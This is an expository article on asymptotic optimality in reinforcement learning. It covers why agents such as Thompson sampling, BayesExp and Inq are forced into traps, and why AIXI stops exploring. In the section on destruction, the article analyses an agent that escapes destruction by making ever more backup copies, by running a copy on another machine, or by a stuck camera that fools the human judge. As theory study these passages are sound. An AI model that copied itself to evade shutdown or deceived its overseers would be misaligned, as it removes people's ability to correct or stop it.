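The environment $\nu$ has no trap, because no action ever prevents the agent from reaching the higher reward later. Even after a billion steps of "up", the agent can still unlock it with 29 steps of "down". The result depends on the agent never knowing whether it has explored enough, whereas the regret result for the heaven-or-hell pair depends on irreversible mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter explain that strong optimality essentially forces the agent to stop exploring, after which the environment can change without the agent finding out.

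The result about computable policies has a shorter proof. If a program can compute $\pi$, then a computable environment can predict $\pi$'s next action and give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. In that environment $\pi$ receives 0 at every step, while the optimal value is always 1, so the average gap is 1. Again there is no trap, since the agent could receive 1 at any step by acting differently.

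This environment is roughly as complex as the policy it defeats, and Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is adversarial in this way. They do see a difficulty if the environment is another learning agent, which could lead to an unlimited arms race in complexity. They also leave open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they think it unlikely. According to Cohen and colleagues, a simple modification of the proof shows that no computable policy, even a random one, is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, the environment can give a reward of 1 for whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to choose. The policy's expected reward is then at most about 1/2 per step, while a reward of 1 is always available. This gap of about 1/2 at every step also rules out weak optimality and optimality in mean.

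With the discount function $1/(k(k+1))$, no policy is weakly optimal, not even an incomputable one, because the agent becomes more far-sighted as it gets older. Exploring far enough ahead then takes a fixed share of all its steps so far. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4, and the agent plays "down" from step 1,000 to step 2,000 to check for a hidden reward. For the first 500 of these steps, the gap between its value and the optimal value is at least about 1/16. Those 500 steps are a quarter of the 2,000 steps so far, so the average gap at step 2,000 is at least about 1/64. The same calculation applies to a run from step one million to step two million. If the agent makes such runs infinitely often, its average gap does not converge to zero.

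A weakly optimal policy must therefore eventually stop making these runs. But in another environment, "down" gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent has played it from any later step $t$ to step $2t$. A policy designed for this environment has a value of at least 5/8, while the value of the policy that has stopped making such runs never exceeds 1/2, so the average gap stays at about 1/8 or more. Leike reports more generally that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if the effective horizon does not grow more slowly than $t$.

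### How randomness helps

Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function that assigns one action to each history, so their theorem covers deterministic policies. In the proof about strong optimality, determinism guarantees that there is a last long run of "down". A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces only one sequence of actions, and if that sequence contained infinitely many long runs, the gap would be large infinitely often.

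A random policy can avoid this, because its value is an average over what it might do next. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. This probability goes to zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million steps. If the choices are independent, the agent explores infinitely often with probability 1.

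The agent also has to avoid committing itself to a whole run in advance. Suppose it starts a 29-step run of "down" with probability $1/t$ and always finishes it. Then it starts such runs infinitely often, and each time its gap in $\mu$ is about 0.12, so it isn't strongly optimal. It does better to decide again at every step, for example by playing "down" with probability $1/\ln t$ until it discovers a hidden reward. Its value in $\mu$ is then at least $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/\ln t)$, which goes to 1/2. It still completes runs of any fixed length $k$, including 29, infinitely often with probability 1, because $(1/\ln t)^k$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $1/t$.

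This policy is strongly optimal in both $\mu$ and $\nu$, but the expected number of completed runs reaches 1 only after more than $10^{60}$ steps, far longer than any real agent would operate.

### Agents with a positive guarantee

Leike argues that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, and for an entire effective horizon each time. Exploring this much also leads it into traps. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI doesn't explore enough to meet the requirement. The agents that succeed all add some form of exploration to a policy that otherwise maximises reward.

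Lattimore and Hutter built the simplest of them. Their agent keeps a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it also starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ steps.

The agent discards an environment from the list as soon as an observation contradicts it. The true environment is on the list and the agent never discards it, so the agent must eventually settle on one model. That model may still be wrong about actions the agent hasn't tried. But if it kept leading to actions much worse than the optimal ones, infinitely many bursts would start at such moments. Under geometric discounting, only a fixed number of steps $h$ matters, and each sufficiently long burst has the same small probability of containing exactly the $h$ actions that are truly best. Eventually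 one burst would contain them, and the resulting percepts would contradict the model, so the agent would discard it.

Meanwhile the bursts take up less and less of the agent's time. With natural logarithms, they account for about 95 of the first million steps. The agent is therefore weakly optimal under geometric discounting, with probability 1. It is incomputable, partly because no program can search the list of all computable environments for the first consistent one.

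#### BayesExp

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, explores only when there is enough to learn. As Leike describes it, the agent calculates before each decision how much information it could expect to gain over the next effective horizon if it only explored. Information gain is the reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which environment is the true one. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step, then recalculates. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

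Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, if the horizon never shrinks and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. An example with a fixed threshold shows why this ratio matters. Suppose the agent starts with 100 bits of uncertainty and explores whenever it expects to gain more than 0.01 bits. On average over its prior, it can explore at most 10,000 times, because it can't expect to gain more than 100 bits in total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if each exploration lasts an effective horizon of 459 steps, the average total is at most 4.59 million steps, which is less than 0.5% of a run of a billion steps.

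In general, the time spent exploring is on the order of $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$, which must be a vanishing share of $t$. Suitable thresholds exist whenever the horizon grows more slowly than $t$. This condition holds for geometric discounting but not for the discount function $1/(k(k+1))$, for which no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal anyway.

#### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandits in 1933. In the version that Leike and colleagues analyse, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the earlier example of the door that leads to heaven with weight 0.4 and to hell with weight 0.6, AIXI stays outside. A Thompson sampler draws the heaven environment with probability 0.4, and if it does, it opens the door.

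Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. They need no condition on how fast the horizon grows. Leike gives an informal explanation, which sorts the environments that the agent might draw by how good their optimal policies look:

- Some environments have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment. Drawing one of these does no harm.
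- Some promise more reward than the true environment can deliver. If the agent draws one, it receives less than expected and shifts weight away from that environment.
- Some promise too little. Their optimal policies may produce exactly the percepts they predict, so following them may teach the agent nothing. But when it draws one of the harmless environments instead, it receives more than these environments predicted, and they lose weight.

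The true environment is itself harmless, and its weight doesn't go to zero. The agent therefore always has some chance of drawing a harmless environment, and in the long run the misleading ones lose their weight. (This explanation is easy to make precise only for deterministic environments. The actual proof measures how far the predictions of the different environments are from each other.)

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal because it commits to a course of action. Leike and colleagues show this with an example developed with Stuart Armstrong. The agent starts in a place where action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps it there, while $\alpha$ gives no reward and takes it to a side passage. In the true environment, $\beta$ then takes the agent straight back, and another $\alpha$ only makes the detour longer. But for every $k$, the class also contains an environment in which playing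 $\alpha$ twice leads to a better reward after step $k$.

The agent can rule out such an environment only by playing $\alpha$ twice after step $k$. There are always environments with larger $k$ that it hasn't ruled out, so with probability 1 it draws such an environment and enters the passage infinitely often. The best action there is to turn back, but the agent plays $\alpha$ again because it is committed to the environment it drew. Its gap at that moment is at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$, which is 0.125 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so the gap doesn't go to zero. The agent is still optimal in mean because the probability that it is in the passage at any given step goes to zero.

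Leike and colleagues expect that Thompson sampling would be strongly optimal if it drew a new environment at every step, given strong assumptions about the discount function. Leike considers drawing a new environment this often very inefficient in practice.

They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues cite them as showing that it is, in all computable environments. The cited proof establishes optimality in mean, which doesn't imply the weak version. The difference could matter most under a discount function such as $1/(k(k+1))$, where the agent would follow each draw for many times as long as it had already been running, like the bandit player who spoils a whole block. If it kept making bad draws, its average gap wouldn't converge.

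Achieving asymptotic optimality can also mean losing a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues consider a bandit with one safe lever that gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and $n$ other levers, exactly one of which gives 1 while the rest give 0. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal prior weights, a Bayesian agent always pulls the safe lever and loses 0.001 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 even if it drops each bad lever after one pull. The Bayesian agent takes about 500,000 steps to lose as much, but it isn't asymptotically optimal under any version of the definition, because it keeps losing 0.001 per step forever.

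#### Inq

Cohen and colleagues introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, and proved that it is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. Nobody had known whether this was possible. Like BayesExp, Inq explores to gain information, but it never commits to a whole phase of exploration.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps from which the agent expects to learn most. At each step it may take the next action of an expedition that starts now, or of one that started up to $m-1$ steps ago. The probability of following any particular one is

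$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, G\right\}$$

where $G$ is the information that the agent expected to gain from the expedition when it started, and $\eta$ is a constant. The rest of the time, Inq does whatever maximises expected reward under its current weights, as AIXI does.

The first term ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1 and makes long expeditions rare. A one-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/2, and each step of a two-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/12. The agent decides separately at each step whether to continue, so it selects both steps with a probability of at most 1/144. For a ten-step expedition, the probability is less than one in $10^{30}$. Cohen and colleagues accept this apparent inefficiency because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would collapse infinitely often, as happens to the Thompson sampler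 in the side passage.

The second term makes exploration fade as the agent learns. Inq's prior gives environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$, with a small $\varepsilon > 0$. This makes its initial uncertainty finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If Inq kept expecting a substantial gain from some $m$-step expedition, it would always have a fixed chance of completing it, and its expected total gain would be infinite. So the expected gain from every expedition goes to zero with probability 1, and so does the overall probability of exploring.

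When even the most informative $m$-step plan would yield almost no new information, Inq's predictions for the next $m$ steps are nearly correct under every plan, so it can choose almost optimally among them. The proof also requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for each $\varepsilon$ there is a single $m$ such that, at every time, the next $m$ steps carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting meets this condition. If the horizon grew without limit, it might grow faster than the range over which Inq could predict accurately. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would then no longer be strongly optimal, and tentatively suspect that no agent would be.

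Like the other agents here, Inq is incomputable for the class of all computable environments, though a program could run it on a finite class. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version on square grids where a single cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling over 50 simulated runs. On a 20-by-20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues attribute this difference to the agents being able to plan only six steps ahead. When the Thompson sampler drew an environment with the reward beyond that range, it moved at random, while the other two always had a reason to visit new cells. The experiment gives some evidence of how quickly the agents explore when exploring well just means visiting new cells, but it doesn't test how they handle dangerous environments.

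The guarantees in the table also hold in environments with traps, but once an agent has fallen into one, they only compare it with other policies that start from inside the trap.

| Agent | Guarantee | Class of environments | Condition on discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent with random bursts | Weak | All deterministic computable environments | Geometric |
| BayesExp | Weak | Any countable class | Horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than $t$ |
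| Thompson sampling | In mean, but not strong; Leike and colleagues leave weak open | Any countable class | None on the horizon |
| Inq | Strong, and therefore also weak and in mean | All computable environments | Bounded horizon |

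## Why does an asymptotically optimal agent end up in the trap?

Under asymptotic optimality, an agent incurs no further loss once it is in a trap. In many environments, even a careful agent cannot meet this standard and stay clear of traps. If an untried action might lead either to a trap or to something much better, an asymptotically optimal agent has to take it sooner or later.

### An untried door

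An invented example shows the conflict. An agent stands in front of a closed door. On each step it can stay put, for a reward of 1/2, or open the door, after which its actions have no effect. In environment $\nu_+$ the door leads to heaven, and the agent receives 1 from that step on. In $\nu_-$ the door leads to hell, and the agent receives 0 from that step on.

While the door is closed, the agent's history is the same in both environments, a run of "stay" actions and rewards of 1/2. So the probability $p_t$ that the door is still closed after $t$ steps is the same in both, and so is the probability $p_\infty$ that the agent never opens it.

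Suppose $p_\infty = 0.2$ and the true environment is $\nu_+$, where the optimal value is always 1. If the door is still closed after $t$ steps, the chance that the agent will ever open it is $1 - p_\infty/p_t$. This chance falls from 0.2 when $p_t = 0.25$ to about 0.01 when $p_t = 0.202$. On the runs where the agent never opens the door, its value therefore approaches 1/2, and so does the gap to the optimal value. These runs have a probability of 0.2, so the agent is neither strongly nor weakly optimal. It isn't optimal in mean either, because the expected gap never falls below 0.1.

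The same argument works for any positive $p_\infty$. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments, under any of the three versions, must therefore have $p_\infty = 0$. But $p_\infty$ doesn't depend on the environment, so the agent also opens the door with probability 1 in $\nu_-$, where the door leads to hell.

The regret after $m$ steps depends on the step $T$ at which the agent opens the door:

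| Behaviour | Regret in $\nu_+$ | Regret in $\nu_-$ |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door at step $T \leq m$ | $(T-1)/2$ | $(m-T+1)/2$ |
| Never opens the door | $m/2$ | $0$ |

If an agent opens the door at step 1,000, its regret in $\nu_+$ stays at 499.5 from then on. In $\nu_-$, its regret is about 499,500 after a million steps and grows by 1/2 with every further step.

In the long run, the two kinds of agent have about the same worst-case regret, since each has a regret of about $m/2$ in one of the environments. But only the agent that opens the door is asymptotically optimal, because opening the door in $\nu_-$ lowers the optimal value to 0, while leaving it closed in $\nu_+$ keeps the optimal value at 1.

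The agent can put off opening the door for as long as it likes, but it can't stay outside forever.

### What the known agents do at the door

Suppose a Thompson sampler gives $\nu_+$ a prior weight of 0.01 and $\nu_-$ a weight of 0.99. Both environments predict the same percepts while the door is closed, so the weights don't change. Each time the agent draws an environment, it has a 0.01 chance of drawing $\nu_+$, and if it does, it opens the door at once. Otherwise it stays outside for one effective horizon and draws again. The chance that it is still outside after $n$ draws is $0.99^n$:

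| Draws | Chance of still being outside |
|---|---|
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent keeps each draw for 459 steps, so 300 draws take 137,700 steps. In the version that Leike and colleagues analyse, $\varepsilon$ falls towards zero, so the agent keeps later draws for longer. It still draws infinitely often, so its chance of avoiding the trap forever is zero.

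A more pessimistic prior only delays the outcome. If $\nu_+$ has a weight of 0.0001, the chance of still being outside falls to 5% after about 30,000 draws instead of 300. (A Bayes-optimal agent would never open the door under either prior, because the expected value of opening it is far below 1/2.)

BayesExp and Inq open the door because they explore to gain information. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the agent's uncertainty about the environment is about 0.081 bits, and opening the door removes all of it. Staying outside removes none, so the expected information gain from opening the door never shrinks while the agent waits. BayesExp therefore opens the door soon after its falling threshold drops below 0.081 bits, if it hasn't already.

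With $\eta = 1$ and information measured in bits, Inq opens the door with probability at least 8% on every step, so the chance that it is still outside after 100 steps is at most about 0.0002. Inq has the strongest guarantee of the known agents, but here it enters hell much sooner than the Thompson sampler.

### The general theorem

Leike concludes informally that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain "hidden treasure". He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it isn't asymptotically optimal.

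This is too strong if taken literally. If the class contains only $\nu_-$, an agent that never opens the door is both optimal and safe. The dilemma arises only if the class also contains an environment where opening the door leads to treasure, and the agent can't tell the two environments apart without opening it.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter later proved a precise version for the class of all computable environments. Cohen presented the result on the forum LessWrong in *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* and described it as unsurprising but useful to cite. Researchers already knew that algorithms designed for low regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps if there are any. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but the theorem shows that it can also lead an agent into a trap.

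The theorem uses four terms:

- An event $E$ is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent is destroyed.
- A context is a set of finite histories that a program can recognise, such as those that end with the robot at the edge of a cliff.
- An event is accessible infinitely often if some context occurs infinitely often and offers a real chance of bringing the event about. More exactly, there must be a computable plan, a fixed number of steps $k$ and a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that following the plan for $k$ steps from that context causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$.
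- The No Heaven assumption rules out that the agent's value in the true environment comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. The proof uses it in the form $\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1$ with probability 1, which means that the value eventually stays below some bound smaller than 1.

Suppose the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Then for any event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or $E$ is accessible only finitely often. If $E$ is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that after some time it has no further opportunities to destroy itself.

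The No Heaven assumption is needed because an agent that already receives nearly the highest possible reward has little more to gain. If staying outside the door gave a reward of 1 instead of 1/2, an agent that never opened it would be optimal in both environments. The assumption is fairly mild, since it allows an agent to receive a reward of 0.999 on every step.

The theorem isn't empty, because Inq, the agent that Cohen and colleagues had introduced earlier, is strongly optimal.

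### Why the agent tries everything

The proof rests on a "try everything" lemma. If a context occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will carry out each computable plan from that context, for any given number of steps, infinitely many times.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1/2 per step on a plateau, and its route repeatedly takes it past a narrow ledge. Crossing the ledge takes ten steps and brings no reward. On the last step, the robot has a 0.001 chance of falling and being destroyed. According to the lemma, if the robot keeps passing the ledge forever, it also crosses the ledge infinitely many times, even though it never finds anything on the other side.

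Suppose instead that the robot crosses the ledge 40 times and then never again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the robot has crossed 41 times, after which every reward is 1. The robot receives the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never crosses a 41st time. In the mimicking environment it could reach heaven by crossing again, but its value stays close to 1/2. (This value accounts for the chance that the robot crosses later, but on such runs that chance shrinks to zero, as it does with the door.) The robot is therefore not strongly optimal in the mimicking environment. The same argument applies if it stops after 40 million crossings, because the class also contains an environment in which heaven follows the next crossing.

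At the start of the ledge, heaven is still ten steps away, which can be a long time for an agent with a short horizon, so the proof proceeds one step at a time. By the argument above, the robot takes the first step onto the ledge infinitely often. Suppose it also takes the first nine steps infinitely often but completes the tenth only 40 times. In the environment where the 41st completion leads to heaven, the robot is then one action away from heaven infinitely often. The optimal value at that point is 1 whatever the horizon, but the robot turns back every time. To be strongly optimal, it must therefore take the tenth step infinitely often as well.

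The plan doesn't need to look promising for the agent to try it. In a comment summarising the result of *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Rohin Shah gives the example of an agent chopping off its own arm. The agent can never rule out that doing so at the next time step would bring the highest reward forever.

One of the theorem's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might always be missing out. A strongly optimal agent in his place would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying very unlikely.

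Lattimore and Hutter wrote that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, but they were considering deterministic policies. The lemma does not contradict them, because a random policy can explore less and less often without ever stopping.

The lemma also limits an apparent advantage of Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues describe its exploration as more reward-oriented than BayesExp's, because it only follows policies that are optimal in some environment of the class. This can rule out many pointless or dangerous actions in a small class, but it rules out very little in the class of all computable environments because, for any plan, some environment in that class rewards it with heaven.

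### From repeated attempts to certain destruction

If the robot crosses the ledge $j$ times, its chance of surviving is $0.999^j$. This is about 37% after 1,000 crossings and about 0.005% after 10,000. In general, if each attempt causes the event $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(E \text{ has not happened after } j \text{ attempts}) \;\leq\; (1-\varepsilon)^j$$

The lemma implies that the number of attempts is infinite if the opportunity keeps coming back forever. The proof counts only attempts that don't overlap in time. The right-hand side therefore goes to zero, so with probability one the robot either falls or eventually stops coming to the ledge.

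Neither the lemma nor the theorem limits how long this takes. A robot that crosses the ledge once every million steps survives for a billion steps on average, and a real robot would probably wear out first. Asymptotic optimality does not specify how fast an agent explores, and that speed determines how dangerous the agent is over a realistic lifetime.

### What changes for weaker versions of optimality

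A more limited version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. A context occurs regularly if the share of time steps at which it occurs stays above some positive number in the long run. An event is regularly accessible if a context that offers a chance of causing it occurs regularly. Under the No Heaven assumption, with probability 1, any event either happens or is not regularly accessible to a weakly optimal agent.

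The proof is nearly the same, but a weakly optimal agent can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. Suppose that the door in the earlier example is unlocked only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and that the agent never opens it. In $\nu_+$, when the door will next be unlocked in $d$ steps, the optimal value is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\gamma^d$ and the agent's value is 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the gaps between these values add up to at most 50 over the steps leading to each opportunity. The first 1,048,576 steps contain 21 opportunities, so the average gap is only about 0.001, and it keeps falling. The agent is weakly optimal in both environments and never goes to hell. A strongly optimal agent would have to open the door, because the gap returns to 1/2 at every opportunity.

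The weak version therefore lets an agent avoid some traps, but only those it can reach less and less often. This excludes a cliff beside the robot's daily route, which remains regularly accessible.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that are only optimal in mean, which may include Thompson sampling. However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter state separately that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the "try everything" lemma, whether or not heaven is accessible. For these three agents, the conclusion about destruction therefore doesn't depend on the No Heaven assumption. BayesExp and Inq don't require the assumption because they explore whenever they expect to learn enough, however much reward they already receive.

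### Destroyed, incapacitated or safe

The theorem applies to every event, including good ones. A strongly optimal agent on the plateau would also eventually reach every summit that stayed accessible and win every lottery it could keep entering. When events exclude each other, the theorem doesn't determine which of them happens.

Suppose the agent stands between two one-way doors and receives a reward of 1/2 per step until it opens one. In the true environment, the left door leads to a safe walled garden that gives 0.9 per step forever, and the right door leads to hell. The No Heaven assumption holds because the value never exceeds 0.9. A strongly optimal agent has to open one of the doors. If it opens the right door, it is destroyed. If it opens the left door, hell becomes inaccessible and the agent is "incapacitated" in the theorem's sense, although it has reached the best place in the environment.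 If the agent has no information about the doors and picks one at random, each outcome has probability 1/2.

The theorem therefore implies certain destruction only if destruction remains accessible wherever the agent goes. Shah thinks this is the normal case. The alternative, he says, is that destroying the agent becomes physically impossible, even for the agent itself, and he considers this unlikely. He seems right about a single robot, since a machine that can act on the world can usually damage itself.

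But "not accessible infinitely often" is a weaker condition than "physically impossible". The definition requires a fixed number of steps $k$ and a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose an agent keeps making backup copies of itself, so that destroying all of them takes longer every year. Any fixed $k$ eventually becomes too small, so the destruction of all copies is not accessible infinitely often, even though it remains possible. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that such an agent will be destroyed.

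It also matters what counts as destruction. The agent never dies in this model, so destruction has to be defined as an event in its history. One definition Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest uses the judgment of a particular person at a computer terminal. The event occurs if at some point this person, shown the history so far and asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, would say yes with a probability above 0.9. In principle, the wiring of the person's brain determines these probabilities, so the event is exactly defined even though nobody could write the definition down.

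Any such definition can go wrong in two ways. First, the event might become inaccessible for an obscure reason unrelated to real incapacity. For example, the agent's camera might get stuck on old footage of an intact robot, so that the person would never answer yes, whatever happened to the real one. Second, a definition might count an agent as destroyed when it has survived. If the agent arranges for a copy to run on another machine before the original stops receiving observations and rewards, some theories of personal identity imply that it still exists. The theorem holds for all such definitions, so anyone who prefers a different one can use it instead. But the event it describes has to be one that is really unlikely to become inaccessible.

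### Does the agent have to take every possibility seriously?

The proof requires a class that contains the mimicking environments, as the class of all computable environments does. One commenter on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* objected that this class includes universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know this won't happen, so they can get optimal results without exploring so exhaustively.

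Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure that the laws of physics won't change. He agreed that the true environment has an optimal policy that one could follow. But he thinks more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it, and being destroyed. His example of the cautious option was slowing down science in certain areas because of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some possible discovery would by default devastate civilisation.

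The objection is correct about the theorem. If the class excludes every environment in which stepping off a cliff leads to heaven, the proof no longer shows that the agent must step off. Cohen's reply doesn't restore the theorem for such a class, but the door example partly supports the reply, because two environments are enough to create the dilemma. Both can obey the known laws of physics and differ only in what an untested drug does to the patient. Whether the dilemma remains depends on whether the class still contains such a pair after the designer has excluded every environment they are willing to rule out.

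Cohen thinks that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted entity. Shah partly disagrees. He argues that once an agent has a good model of the world, it can limit its exploration to things it is uncertain about but confident will do no permanent harm. For example, he tries unfamiliar foods without knowing whether he will like them, because he is quite confident that they won't poison him.

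These views are compatible. An agent that explored only what it considered harmless would leave the door closed in $\nu_+$, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal in both environments. An agent that explores as Shah describes therefore isn't a counterexample to the theorem. Such an agent also needs its confidence that an action is harmless to be justified, and in the class of all computable environments no amount of experience can establish that an untried food is harmless. That confidence has to come partly from a prior or from someone who already knows.

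Another commenter concluded that even weak asymptotic optimality is too strong, and asked what weaker guarantee would still be useful. Cohen's only good answer was a guarantee of eventually doing at least as well as a mentor.

A third proposal in the discussion was to compare the agent only with policies too simple to encode the best answer. For example, if describing the best policy took 1,000 symbols, the comparison would allow only policies of up to 100. The commenter who proposed this pointed out that most natural classes of policies would still include some that pick the best answer by luck. In the door example, "open it now" and "never open it" are both about as simple as a policy can be, and one of them is optimal in each environment, so no reasonable limit on complexity would exclude them.

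## Which negative results about AIXI depend on traps?

Negative results about AIXI differ in how they depend on traps. The theorem about certain destruction covers only asymptotically optimal agents, and AIXI isn't one of them. AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal doesn't depend on traps. With a badly chosen prior, AIXI can perform poorly just because it believes in a trap that may not exist. Other proofs use environments with real traps, though milder environments would often suffice.

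### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter once conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can fall short of the optimum, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any prior the designer fixes in advance. Lattimore and Hutter call this result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way.

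Leike gives a short version of the proof. In environment $\mu$, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1/2. The action "search" starts a detour without reward, which eventually brings the agent back to where it was. If the agent leaves at step $t$, only a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight is left when it returns, so the value of leaving is at most $1/t$. The detour therefore gets longer the later the agent leaves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 688 steps if the agent leaves at step 1,000 and 1,375 steps if it leaves at step one million.

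Suppose AIXI searched infinitely often in $\mu$. Two facts about Bayesian agents rule this out:

- AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, with probability 1. When it sets out on a very late search, it must therefore expect a value close to 0.
- The weight that AIXI gives to $\mu$ never falls below the prior weight $w(\mu)$, because $\mu$ is deterministic and no percept contradicts it. An agent that stays receives 1/2 per step in $\mu$, so AIXI's best plan always has an expected value of at least $w(\mu)/2$.

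For example, if $w(\mu) = 0.01$, AIXI can always expect at least 0.005 from its best plan, while a search at step 1,000 is worth at most 0.001. AIXI may still search later if it overestimates a search's value, but its predictions about its own policy improve, and after some step $t_0$ it never searches again.

Now let $\nu$ be identical to $\mu$ until $t_0$, after which "search" gives a reward of 1 immediately, with no detour. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so in $\nu$ it also stays forever. Its value is 1/2 and the optimal value is 1, so the gap is exactly 1/2 at every step after $t_0$. This rules out all three versions of asymptotic optimality. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough.

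Neither environment contains a trap. The detours in $\mu$ always end, and in $\nu$ the agent could start receiving a reward of 1 per step at any time after $t_0$ by choosing the other action. $\nu$ is even recoverable, since any detour the agent began before $t_0$ ends after finitely many steps. Yet AIXI's regret in $\nu$ grows by 1/2 per step, as fast as if it were trapped where it could earn only half the achievable reward, so traps are not the only source of linear regret.

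### How little it takes to stop

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a smaller class of environments, which can be pictured as a machine with two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The late lever either gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a prior weight of 1/2 to the late lever giving 0 forever and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each finite $i$, counted from 0, so the chance that the late lever gives 1 from the start is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

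If the agent never tries the late lever, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries the late lever once, at step 0, and returns to the safe lever if it receives nothing. With probability 1/4 it receives 1 forever, and otherwise it loses one step's reward:

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

So the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early on. But suppose it tries the late lever at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the chance that the lever will ever pay drops to 1/103. Even if we generously assume that the lever starts paying at once whenever it pays at all, another test is worth at most

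$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent doesn't test again. Waiting doesn't help, because pulling the safe lever gives no information about the late one. The chance that the late lever has started giving rewards rises over time, but it can't exceed 1/103.

The same calculation shows how soon exploration can end:

| Step of the last failed test | Chance that the late lever ever pays | Upper bound on the value of another test |
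|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
| 9 | 0.083 | 0.496 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.455 |

A single failure at step 9 or later permanently ends exploration. A more patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ also gives up, but only after a failure at step 99 or later. If the late lever starts giving a reward at step 200 and the agent last tested it at step 100, the agent receives 1/2 per step forever, even though a single pull of that lever from step 200 onward would give a reward of 1.

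### A trap that exists only in the prior

AIXI's prior depends on the length of programs, and so on the computer they are written for. This choice matters little for sequence prediction. A universal predictor makes a bounded number of errors on any computable sequence, and changing the computer changes this bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that nothing similar holds for AIXI. A suitable computer gives AIXI a "dogmatic prior", which makes it follow almost any chosen policy.

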